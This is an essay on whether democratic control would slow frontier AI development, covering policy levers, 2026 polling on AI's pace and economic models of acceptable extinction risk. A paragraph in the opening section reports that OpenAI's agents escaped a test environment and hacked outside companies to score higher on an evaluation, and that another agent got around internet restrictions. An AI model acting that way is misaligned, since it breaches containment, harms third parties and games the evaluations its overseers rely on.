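# Would Democratic Control of AI Development Slow the Frontier?

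## Who sets the pace of AI development, and what democratic control would change

Frontier AI development means building the most capable AI systems of the day and training models to surpass them. A few American companies do most of it, among them OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Many Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Whether giving the public more power over these companies would slow it down depends on who controls the pace now and what a new controller could change.

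The *frontier* includes both the leading AI systems and the training runs meant to surpass them. Slowing it means lengthening the time until anyone reaches a given level of AI capability, by any method. If one company pauses for three months but a rival reaches the same capability when it would have been reached anyway, the frontier has not slowed. *Democratic control* means arrangements that let citizens, directly or through people they elect or select, make binding decisions about AI developers. A consultation that a company can ignore does not count.

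### What moves the frontier

AI progress depends on computing power, data centers, research, and decisions about when to train and release models. Developers train models on specialised chips in data centers, which need land, electricity and a great deal of money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Few firms can afford it. In March 2024, *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) estimated that Microsoft, Google and Amazon controlled about two-thirds of the global market for the cloud computing that developers use to train and run AI.

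Research lets a developer get more capability out of the same chips, and AI systems now do part of that research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. People in the field use the term recursive self-improvement for AI speeding up the development of its own successors.

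The loop affects which company decisions matter most. A developer chooses when to begin pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and when to begin reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. It then chooses when to give the model to its own researchers and when to release it to customers. The public sees only the release, but the model already speeds up work on the next one once researchers are using it, so delaying the release may not slow the frontier. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, made a similar distinction in September, when he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

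### Who decides now

Executives set the pace of AI development, within what their investors will fund. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so its share price now reflects how investors value its delays every trading day.

Since the spring of 2026, the US executive branch has also influenced these decisions. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and the Trump administration began acting as gatekeeper. Anthropic then suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reported. These interventions governed access to finished models but did not stop either company from training new ones.

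This is already democratic control in a thin sense, because Americans elected the president whose officials acted. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, the manifesto of One Project, an organisation that campaigns for public governance of AI, takes the opposite view. It describes as arbitrary power the Department of War's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to remove safety guardrails while accepting nearly identical terms from a competitor. The question is therefore whether more public control than exists today, under steadier rules, would slow the frontier.

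The companies have sometimes slowed their own training. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that in August it held back part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India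 reported. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman later wrote, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause had hurt the company competitively.

Calls for a general slowdown came from the same people. In late July 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace deliberately, but did not ask for a stop. In September Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical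 levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay.

Anthropic then took modest action. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. He himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. If a generation of models took six months, a 14-day wait would add at most about 8% to that time, and a 90-day wait at most about 50%. The added time could be less because researchers keep working with the older model while they wait.

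Observers disagree about how far to trust such restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes but notes that he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public, and expects the company to revise its commitments whenever they get in its way. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, claimed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override certain state AI laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. These criticisms establish that nobody outside the companies set the length of a pause or could have extended it, though they do not show that the pauses were fake.

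### Ways to slow, and rules that leave the pace alone

A government that wanted to slow frontier AI could intervene at several points, most bluntly at the training run. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal regulation exists. A narrower policy would make a pause conditional on test results. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions: developers pause voluntarily under public pressure; they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions; they hire one common auditor and all pause if any model fails; or the law requires them to run the tests and stop when dangerous capabilities appear. Only the legal version would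 still require a company to stop if it changed its mind.

Another form of control is a cap on the chips or calculations a developer may use for a training run. A cap would be relatively easy to enforce because a few states control the supply chain for advanced chips. Its weakness is that research keeps increasing what a fixed amount of computing can do. Licensing would require a company to get permission before it trains or deploys a model. Amodei's November proposals include something similar, a government power to block models that fail independent safety tests. The effect of licensing depends largely on the stage at which permission is required. A licence to sell a model delays customers' access to it, while a licence to train one, or to use it in research on its successor, directly affects the frontier.

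Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on AI data centers, which would ban them for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Lawmakers in at least twelve states have introduced similar proposals, and Maine's passed both chambers before the governor vetoed it, according to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*. A moratorium would slow training only if developers could not build elsewhere.

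Much regulation affects none of these points. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require frontier developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results, a safety framework and an account of each model's capabilities and risks. A company can do all of this and still train its next model on schedule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the California law and kept its own safety policy alongside it. Reporting can still matter indirectly, as when Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos led the administration to get involved. But a reporting law regulates AI without directly slowing it, and a poll that finds support for "regulation" does not show which kind people had in mind.

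### What democratic control could look like, and the chain it depends on

Elected legislatures, the most familiar form of democratic control, can write any of the rules above or decline to. In a referendum, citizens vote on a measure themselves. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery like a jury, who hear experts and deliberate before they decide. One Project wants such assemblies to set binding limits for all AI companies, with technical bodies to carry them out and referendums to ratify the results. There is little experience of this with AI. One Project notes that OpenAI paid for experiments in democratic input in 2023 and that none became binding. Public ownership would give citizens a governing share in the companies, so that they could make decisions from inside. Under the "public option" that Nathan Sanders and colleagues propose, by contrast, a federal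 agency would build its own models to compete with private ones, which would add a developer but leave the others free to set their own pace.

For any of these to slow the frontier, four things have to be true.

1. The public wants AI to advance more slowly.
2. It still wants this when slowness costs something, such as income, jobs or a lead over a rival country.
3. Institutions carry the wish into binding decisions.
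4. Those decisions slow the frontier, and do not merely delay a product, burden one company or move the work abroad.

The argument needs every premise to be true, so strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all of them are true would be about 41%. There also tends to be more evidence for the early premises, which pollsters can test by asking people, than for the later ones, which need a record of votes and laws.

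Executives and officials already impose some delay, so democratic control slows the frontier only if citizens would impose more than the people now in charge. Voters might bring about a strict law that adds little delay because a frightened industry was about to slow down anyway, though the law might add a great deal if the industry's fear faded once its share prices fell.

### The case for

The best argument that democratic control would slow the frontier starts with the choice each company faces. Suppose two developers can each slow down or race. If both slow, each gets a result worth 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If a law imposes a penalty worth 2 on anyone who races, racing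 alone yields 2 and racing together yields 0 each. Slowing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and because both companies would slow, neither would lose ground to the other by complying.

One Project calls democratic control the only exit from a race to the bottom and compares it to arms control. People inside the race largely agree that competition is the problem. *Pacing the Frontier* cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab can step back alone. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, though he says some of these are legally difficult without government support. OpenAI asked in November for shared standards that would not penalise caution.

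The penalty has to be real, though, and someone has to detect the racing. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in each company, and he cites the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He argues that evaluators who work beside employees for a fraction of the pay will either end up applying for jobs there or be outmatched.

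A penalty changes the payoffs in the same way whether a parliament, a president or an international agency sets it, so the case for common rules is not in itself a case for democratic ones. One Project concedes that any binding standard would help, and bases its case for a democratic one on legitimacy, resistance to industry lobbying and durability when governments change. These are reasons to expect the rules to last, but not to expect citizens to choose slow ones. One Project does not quite promise that they would, saying that its plan would slow "reckless development" and maximise speed in the right direction.

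Sanders and Casar promise to slow frontier AI development. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, supporting a moratorium on superintelligence.

### The case against

Few people defend the opposite position in full, and critics dispute different premises. The economic objection is that delay would cost voters money. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those same stocks. Voters may therefore support caution in principle but oppose it if it shrinks their pensions. Company leaders and politicians also warn that delay could give China the lead.

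Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He has also doubted that political institutions can keep up. In June he compared them to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. One Project answers that a citizens' assembly can produce policy in weeks. That is true of recommendations, but it leaves out the time needed to pass a law, staff an agency and win the court cases.

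Some critics who want much stronger action doubt that the kinds of rules now proposed would slow AI development. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulators cannot reliably tell which models will prove dangerous, so case-by-case approval would let companies carry on as before, with official endorsement. Industry influence could also produce this outcome. In One Project's history of American radio, Congress declared the airwaves public and made broadcasters trustees, but lobbying removed every meaningful obligation over the following decades.

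Elected officials are not always more cautious than executives. In September 2026, Amodei asked for a slowdown and his main rivals backed him, but President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. One president's refusal is poor evidence of what voters want, since they chose him for many reasons, few of them related to AI.

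## What the public says about the pace of AI

Most Americans say that AI is moving too fast, and pollsters using quite different methods found this throughout 2026. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the news agency and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. NORC picks its panel members at random, so people cannot sign themselves up. The margin of error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

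Other pollsters asked much the same question earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found six in ten registered voters in January, and Blue Rose Research (2026), a political polling firm, found 57% in March. YouGov, which polls for The Economist, found 71% in a survey of 9–11 May and 65% in one that ended on 1 June.

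| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | Right pace | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | a few percent |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research | March | 6,594 people | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | US adults | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
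| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

An April poll by Public First for POLITICO found a much lower share, with 44% of Americans thinking AI was developing too quickly, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). That was still the most common answer.

It is less clear who thinks AI is moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast", a gap of 22 points. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, the gap was only five points, with Democrats at 71% and Republicans at 66%. President Trump opposed a slowdown in September, so some Republicans may have followed his lead, but differences in the two polls' samples and wording could also explain the change on their own. The polls contradict each other on age. AP-NORC found more worry about speed among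 people under 30 than among those over 60, while a Fox News poll in January found the reverse.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said so of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Most said the same of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, about half of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as very important, so they did not have to say whether they would give up growth for control. Pollsters have asked that question separately, and a later section covers the answers.

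### What has changed since 2023

Concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has barely moved since. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned. By summer 2023, 52% were. The share was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The share who were more excited fell from 15% to 9% between December 2022 and June 2026.

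Fear of catastrophe has been just as steady. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk (Reuters, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*).

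Views of AI's ordinary effects have moved more. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then rose to 39%, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The share changed most among adults under 30, rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In Quinnipiac University's telephone polls, the share who said AI does more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over the same months, the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share who saw more good than harm fell by four. Much of the rise may therefore come from people who had been undecided.

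In August 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. That is almost the same as YouGov's 71% in May 2026, though the 2023 question was about what people wanted and the 2026 question was about how they judged the current speed. If the two are roughly comparable, a majority of voters has preferred a slower pace for nearly three years, during which AI development sped up.

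### Four opinions that polls run together

People can agree that AI is moving too fast without agreeing on a remedy. They might want the government to regulate AI, developers to pause, or a law to ban superintelligence. Someone can support any one of these and reject the others, but headlines often treat them as the same view.

Regulation is the most popular option. In March 2026, 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% eleven months earlier (Quinnipiac University, 2026). In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter rules. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reported for Fox News that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent.

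But these respondents may have had many different rules in mind. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 68% of adults wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety and 61% to ensure economic stability. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation by the consumer advocacy group, includes polls in which large majorities supported labels on AI-generated political advertisements and parental controls on chatbots, neither of which would restrict the training of AI models.

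Support is somewhat lower when people are asked about speed. In a poll ending on 20 September 2026, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing down AI development would be good or bad. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said good and 13% said bad. Almost a third were unsure or gave no answer, so the size of the majority could still change a good deal.

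People are more divided over a pause. Between 13 and 15 September, Public First asked 2,064 adults whether developers should pause to reduce the risks or carry on. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% chose a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. Of those who had voted Democratic in 2024, 58% chose a pause, compared with 44% of Republican voters. That same month, the polling firm Data for Progress described the Sanders and Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63% were in favour.

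Opposition to superintelligence is about as common as support for a pause. In September 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether regulation should aim to prevent it. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63% agreed, and PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. Three years later the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it, though this does not necessarily mean they would support a criminal law against it. It also reported that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such AI.

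Very few people want AI to stop altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, described the prevailing view as wanting to slow AI down but keep it, partly because most respondents thought the country needed it to compete and expected it to bring medical discoveries. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of Americans surveyed disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. Even the stricter positions tend to be conditional. In a 2025 poll listed by Public Citizen, 57% of adults rejected developing "expert-level" AI under current conditions, but only 17% thought nobody should ever build it. The other 40% wanted a halt until developers could show that it was safe and controllable.

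This pattern is more consistent with support for a conditional pause or a training licence than for a permanent ban. It is also consistent with a general wish for caution that no particular policy would satisfy.

### How the answers can mislead

Small differences in wording change poll results. Quinnipiac found that 51% of Americans thought AI development was moving faster than they had expected. A headline could easily misreport this as "too fast", but people may be surprised by the pace and still welcome it. Fox News asked in January about the "use" of AI, which could make respondents think of chatbots in classrooms more than training runs.

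Whether a poll records people as unsure also matters. Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% are nearly identical, but 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure and almost none of AP-NORC's were. Among people who gave an opinion, Pew's figure is 75% and AP-NORC's is 65%. Unsure people may have leaned towards "about right" when AP-NORC's interviewers pressed them for an answer. If so, the size of the majority for "too fast" depends partly on how easily respondents could avoid answering.

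Polls about AI and human extinction get very different results depending on how the question is worded. YouGov asked people whether they agreed with a claim by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, without attributing it to him, that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. When Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI *could* get out of control and put humankind at risk, 62% said yes. These answers are compatible, since many people think something could happen without thinking it likely, but advocates can choose whichever number suits their argument.

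People also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In March 2026, Ipsos found that 66% of Americans agreed that the development of AI needed to slow down and 76% agreed that people needed to keep up with its advance, so at least 42% must have agreed with both. YouGov likewise found that majorities agreed with an optimistic remark by Google's chief executive and a sceptical one from the pope. Acquiescence has limits, as the reception of Yudkowsky's claim shows, and the two Ipsos statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a worker may learn to use AI precisely because nobody is slowing it down. Still, asking people to accept or reject a single proposal will usually make that proposal look more popular than it is. Public First found 48% support when it asked people to choose between a pause and its alternative, while Data for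 Progress found 68% when it described a bill and asked whether people supported it.

The Data for Progress question also combined two policies, a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Voters had to accept or refuse both, so the 68% doesn't measure support for the pause alone.

Some respondents probably formed their opinions during the interview. In Quinnipiac's survey, 34% of adults said they knew "just some" about AI and 19% "hardly anything". Jain found that only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two, and they made up a quarter of all voters. These voters may not really believe the answer they gave, or they may believe it and feel helpless, like the Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Either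 way, their opinion puts little pressure on politicians. A later section looks at how much it affects elections.

Sponsors also choose a poll's wording. The Future of Life Institute, which supports a moratorium on superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). "Until safety is proven" invites agreement, because objecting can sound like accepting AI that hasn't been proven safe. Public Citizen goes beyond its own evidence when it claims that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", since only 17% in a poll it lists wanted to rule out expert-level AI for good. But sponsorship cannot explain the basic finding. Pew and AP-NORC do not advocate a policy,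 Fox News has a conservative audience, and all three found that about 60% or more thought AI was moving too fast.

### Using AI while wanting it to slow down

Americans are using AI more as they grow warier of it. Quinnipiac found that the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* reports that 60% had used AI to look up the answer to a question. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 48% of registered voters used AI at least monthly by December 2025, up six points since June.

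People's use of AI is weak evidence that they approve of how fast it is improving, although an economist might say that what people do reveals more than what they tell pollsters. Using ChatGPT creates revenue for OpenAI, but a person can want the current version without being in a hurry for the next one. One person's refusal to use AI also would not slow its development, and that person might lose an advantage at work.

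People judge AI more favorably when they think about their own lives. In YouGov's June poll, 37% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives and 35% a negative one, while 17% expected a positive effect on the economy and 41% a negative one. Quinnipiac found the same split over work: 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of people with a job were concerned that it might make their own obsolete. Voters might therefore support a slowdown for the country's sake but resist one that took away something they used. It is hard to say how much using AI softens opinion, because users are divided. In Quinnipiac's survey, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very excited about it (12%, against 3% of those who knew hardly anything) and also the most likely to be very concerned (50%, against 31%).

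### Whether opinion survives information and argument

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test, a researcher left Anthropic warning of extinction, and the heads of the leading laboratories asked for a slower pace. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Opinion hardly moved. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 65% in YouGov's poll at the start of June and 64% in AP-NORC's at the end of September. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change no larger than the poll's margin of error. The majority view did not depend on ignorance of the news, and people who already thought AI was moving too fast may have taken the events as confirmation.

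Deliberative surveys give a cross-section of the public a more balanced case than the news does, then record what they think. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland runs such surveys online. Its respondents read a short briefing on a proposal, rate arguments for and against it that experts from both camps have checked, and then make a recommendation. In its 2024 survey on AI, roughly four in five respondents, including majorities in both parties, favoured requiring AI systems that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use. Respondents therefore supported regulation even after reading the case against it. However, the proposals mostly concerned finished products in fields such as hiring and lending, rather than the training of AI systems.

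Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses deliberative polling, in which a sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the issues in moderated small groups, question experts, and then answer the questionnaire again to show how their views changed. In October 2023 the lab ran a forum for Meta with more than 1,500 people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. By the end, a majority in each country thought AI had had a positive effect, and most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. Informed discussion evidently does not push people towards alarm by itself. But Meta had convened the forum to learn how its chatbots should behave, so participants discussed its products and not whether it should delay training its next model.

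During its presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024, Belgium invited 60 randomly chosen residents to a citizens' panel, where they met over three weekends, heard experts and wrote messages for European leaders. They were enthusiastic about AI's uses and demanded human oversight. Sixty people cannot statistically represent a population, though they can show what ordinary citizens conclude when they have time. The panel's subject was the place of AI in European society, which is much broader than how fast a few American companies improve their models.

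The three exercises suggest that people still want oversight and still see benefits after hearing arguments, but none tested whether people become more or less supportive of slowing the frontier. A useful experiment would give a random sample the strongest cases for and against delay, and ask the same question about training runs before and after.

### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

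Even a stable, informed majority opinion would not prove that the public should have more control over AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that calls for wider participation in decisions about AI are mistaken. In his view, democratic legitimacy is required of institutions that exercise political power over people, and most of what AI developers do is not an exercise of such power. He also argues that participation would duplicate the work of the legislatures, courts and agencies that already govern technology. Because it takes time and money, which better-off people have more of, it can worsen the inequalities it is meant to reduce. Majorities also overlook moral problems that do not affect them, and he thinks injustice caused by AI calls for direct remedies rather than more participation. Himmelreich would prefer to make existing executive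 and administrative bodies more democratic.

The objection about legitimacy looks weaker for frontier AI than for a company's recommendation software. A developer whose agents can break into another firm's computers imposes risks on people who never agreed to them and cannot avoid them by choosing another product. The objection about redundancy assumes that existing institutions are already doing the work, but Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by the November elections. Paying a small assembly chosen by lottery would reduce the unfairness of asking volunteers for their time. His worry about blind spots is harder to dismiss, because a majority that fears for its jobs could ignore patients who would gain from faster medical research.

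Much of his argument does not count against democratic control in the sense used here, because he favours existing channels, and a statute passed by elected representatives is one of them. Ordinary Americans seem to hold a similar view. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, the leading answers were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific bodies, with technology companies fourth. The University of Wisconsin–Madison found that people wanted policy debates to focus slightly more on science than on the public's values.

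Americans have little faith in the politicians who would have to set up an AI regulator. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. In May, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure the technology was used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Fox News found in December 2025 that voters who wanted caution were split over who should oversee AI: 28% would leave it to the technology industry, 26% to the states, 24% to Congress and 11% to the president. A regulator can slow a training run only if an elected body gives it the power to do so, and there is no majority for any one body.

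## When a voter would gain from slower AI

A voter who wants slower AI may or may not benefit from it. A well-informed voter who considered only their own interests would weigh the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe against the chance that AI brings them a longer life and a higher income.

### The highest risk worth taking

Suppose a new technology would make life better but has a one-time chance, d, of killing everyone. The voter's remaining life is worth V0 without the technology and V1 with it, and death is worth zero. The voter should accept the technology only if (1 − d) × V1 is greater than V0, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − V0/V1. If the technology makes life 25% more valuable, V0/V1 is 0.8 and the voter should accept any risk below 20%. If it makes life only 5% more valuable, the limit is just under 5%.

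This rule compares having the technology now with never having it, but a voter can also choose to wait. Someone whose limit is 20% and who thinks the risk today is 10% should prefer AI now to no AI. But if a year of safety research would cut the risk to 5%, and waiting would reduce the value of their future by 1%, then waiting gives them 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94% of V1, compared with 90% for going ahead now. A voter can therefore gain from slower AI even if they would accept today's risk.

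### Jones's model: income against extinction

To use the rule, a voter needs to know how much better AI would make life. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, offers a way to estimate this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years, but that each year of using it carries some chance of ending humanity.

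Jones then values a year of life using estimates for the United States of around $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 worth of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that growth adds, so people should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and they should stop immediately. Jones admits that these two risks are "completely made up", but they show how a small disagreement about danger can reverse the decision.

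As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, so they would give up more dollars for a year of life. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the harm from a 1% risk equals the benefit of the growth, and people should stop using the AI. How soon they get there depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, and people should keep using the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much satisfaction as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of about 4%.

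Jones also builds a version with a single, one-time risk, which fits the rule above directly. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying in any year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. People also discount the future by 1% a year, meaning that they care slightly less about each later year. With γ at 2, a year's satisfaction is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. The 7 is a ceiling that no income can exceed, and Jones sets it so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. Adding up all future years gives the value of a life:

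V = 7 / (discount rate + death rate) − 1 / (discount rate + death rate + growth rate)

Without AI, V0 is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325.

In the first case, AI raises growth to 10% and changes nothing else. V1 is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would raise V1 only to 350 and the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%, because the average American is already fairly close to that maximum.

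In the second case, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. V1 is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the limit rises to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does, because a person can enjoy each added year about as much as the last.

| How fast extra income loses value | Highest acceptable risk: faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk: faster growth and half the death rate |
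|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 (slowly) | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 (very quickly) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

A voter with a γ of 2 or 3 who puts the risk at 10% should therefore refuse an AI that only makes people richer but accept one that also doubles their lifespan. Much of the disagreement between cautious and eager voters could be about whether AI will bring major medical advances. Halving the death rate is a generous assumption, and Jones offers it as a scenario rather than a forecast.

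Jones adds up the welfare of the whole population, but the arithmetic is the same for one selfish person who discounts the future at 1%. He points out that many people think it worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number to die separately, which would lower the limits. His model leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden's (2024) post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* extends the model and lets a pause reduce the risk. After correcting an error in his code, Houlden found that some pause was best in certain cases.

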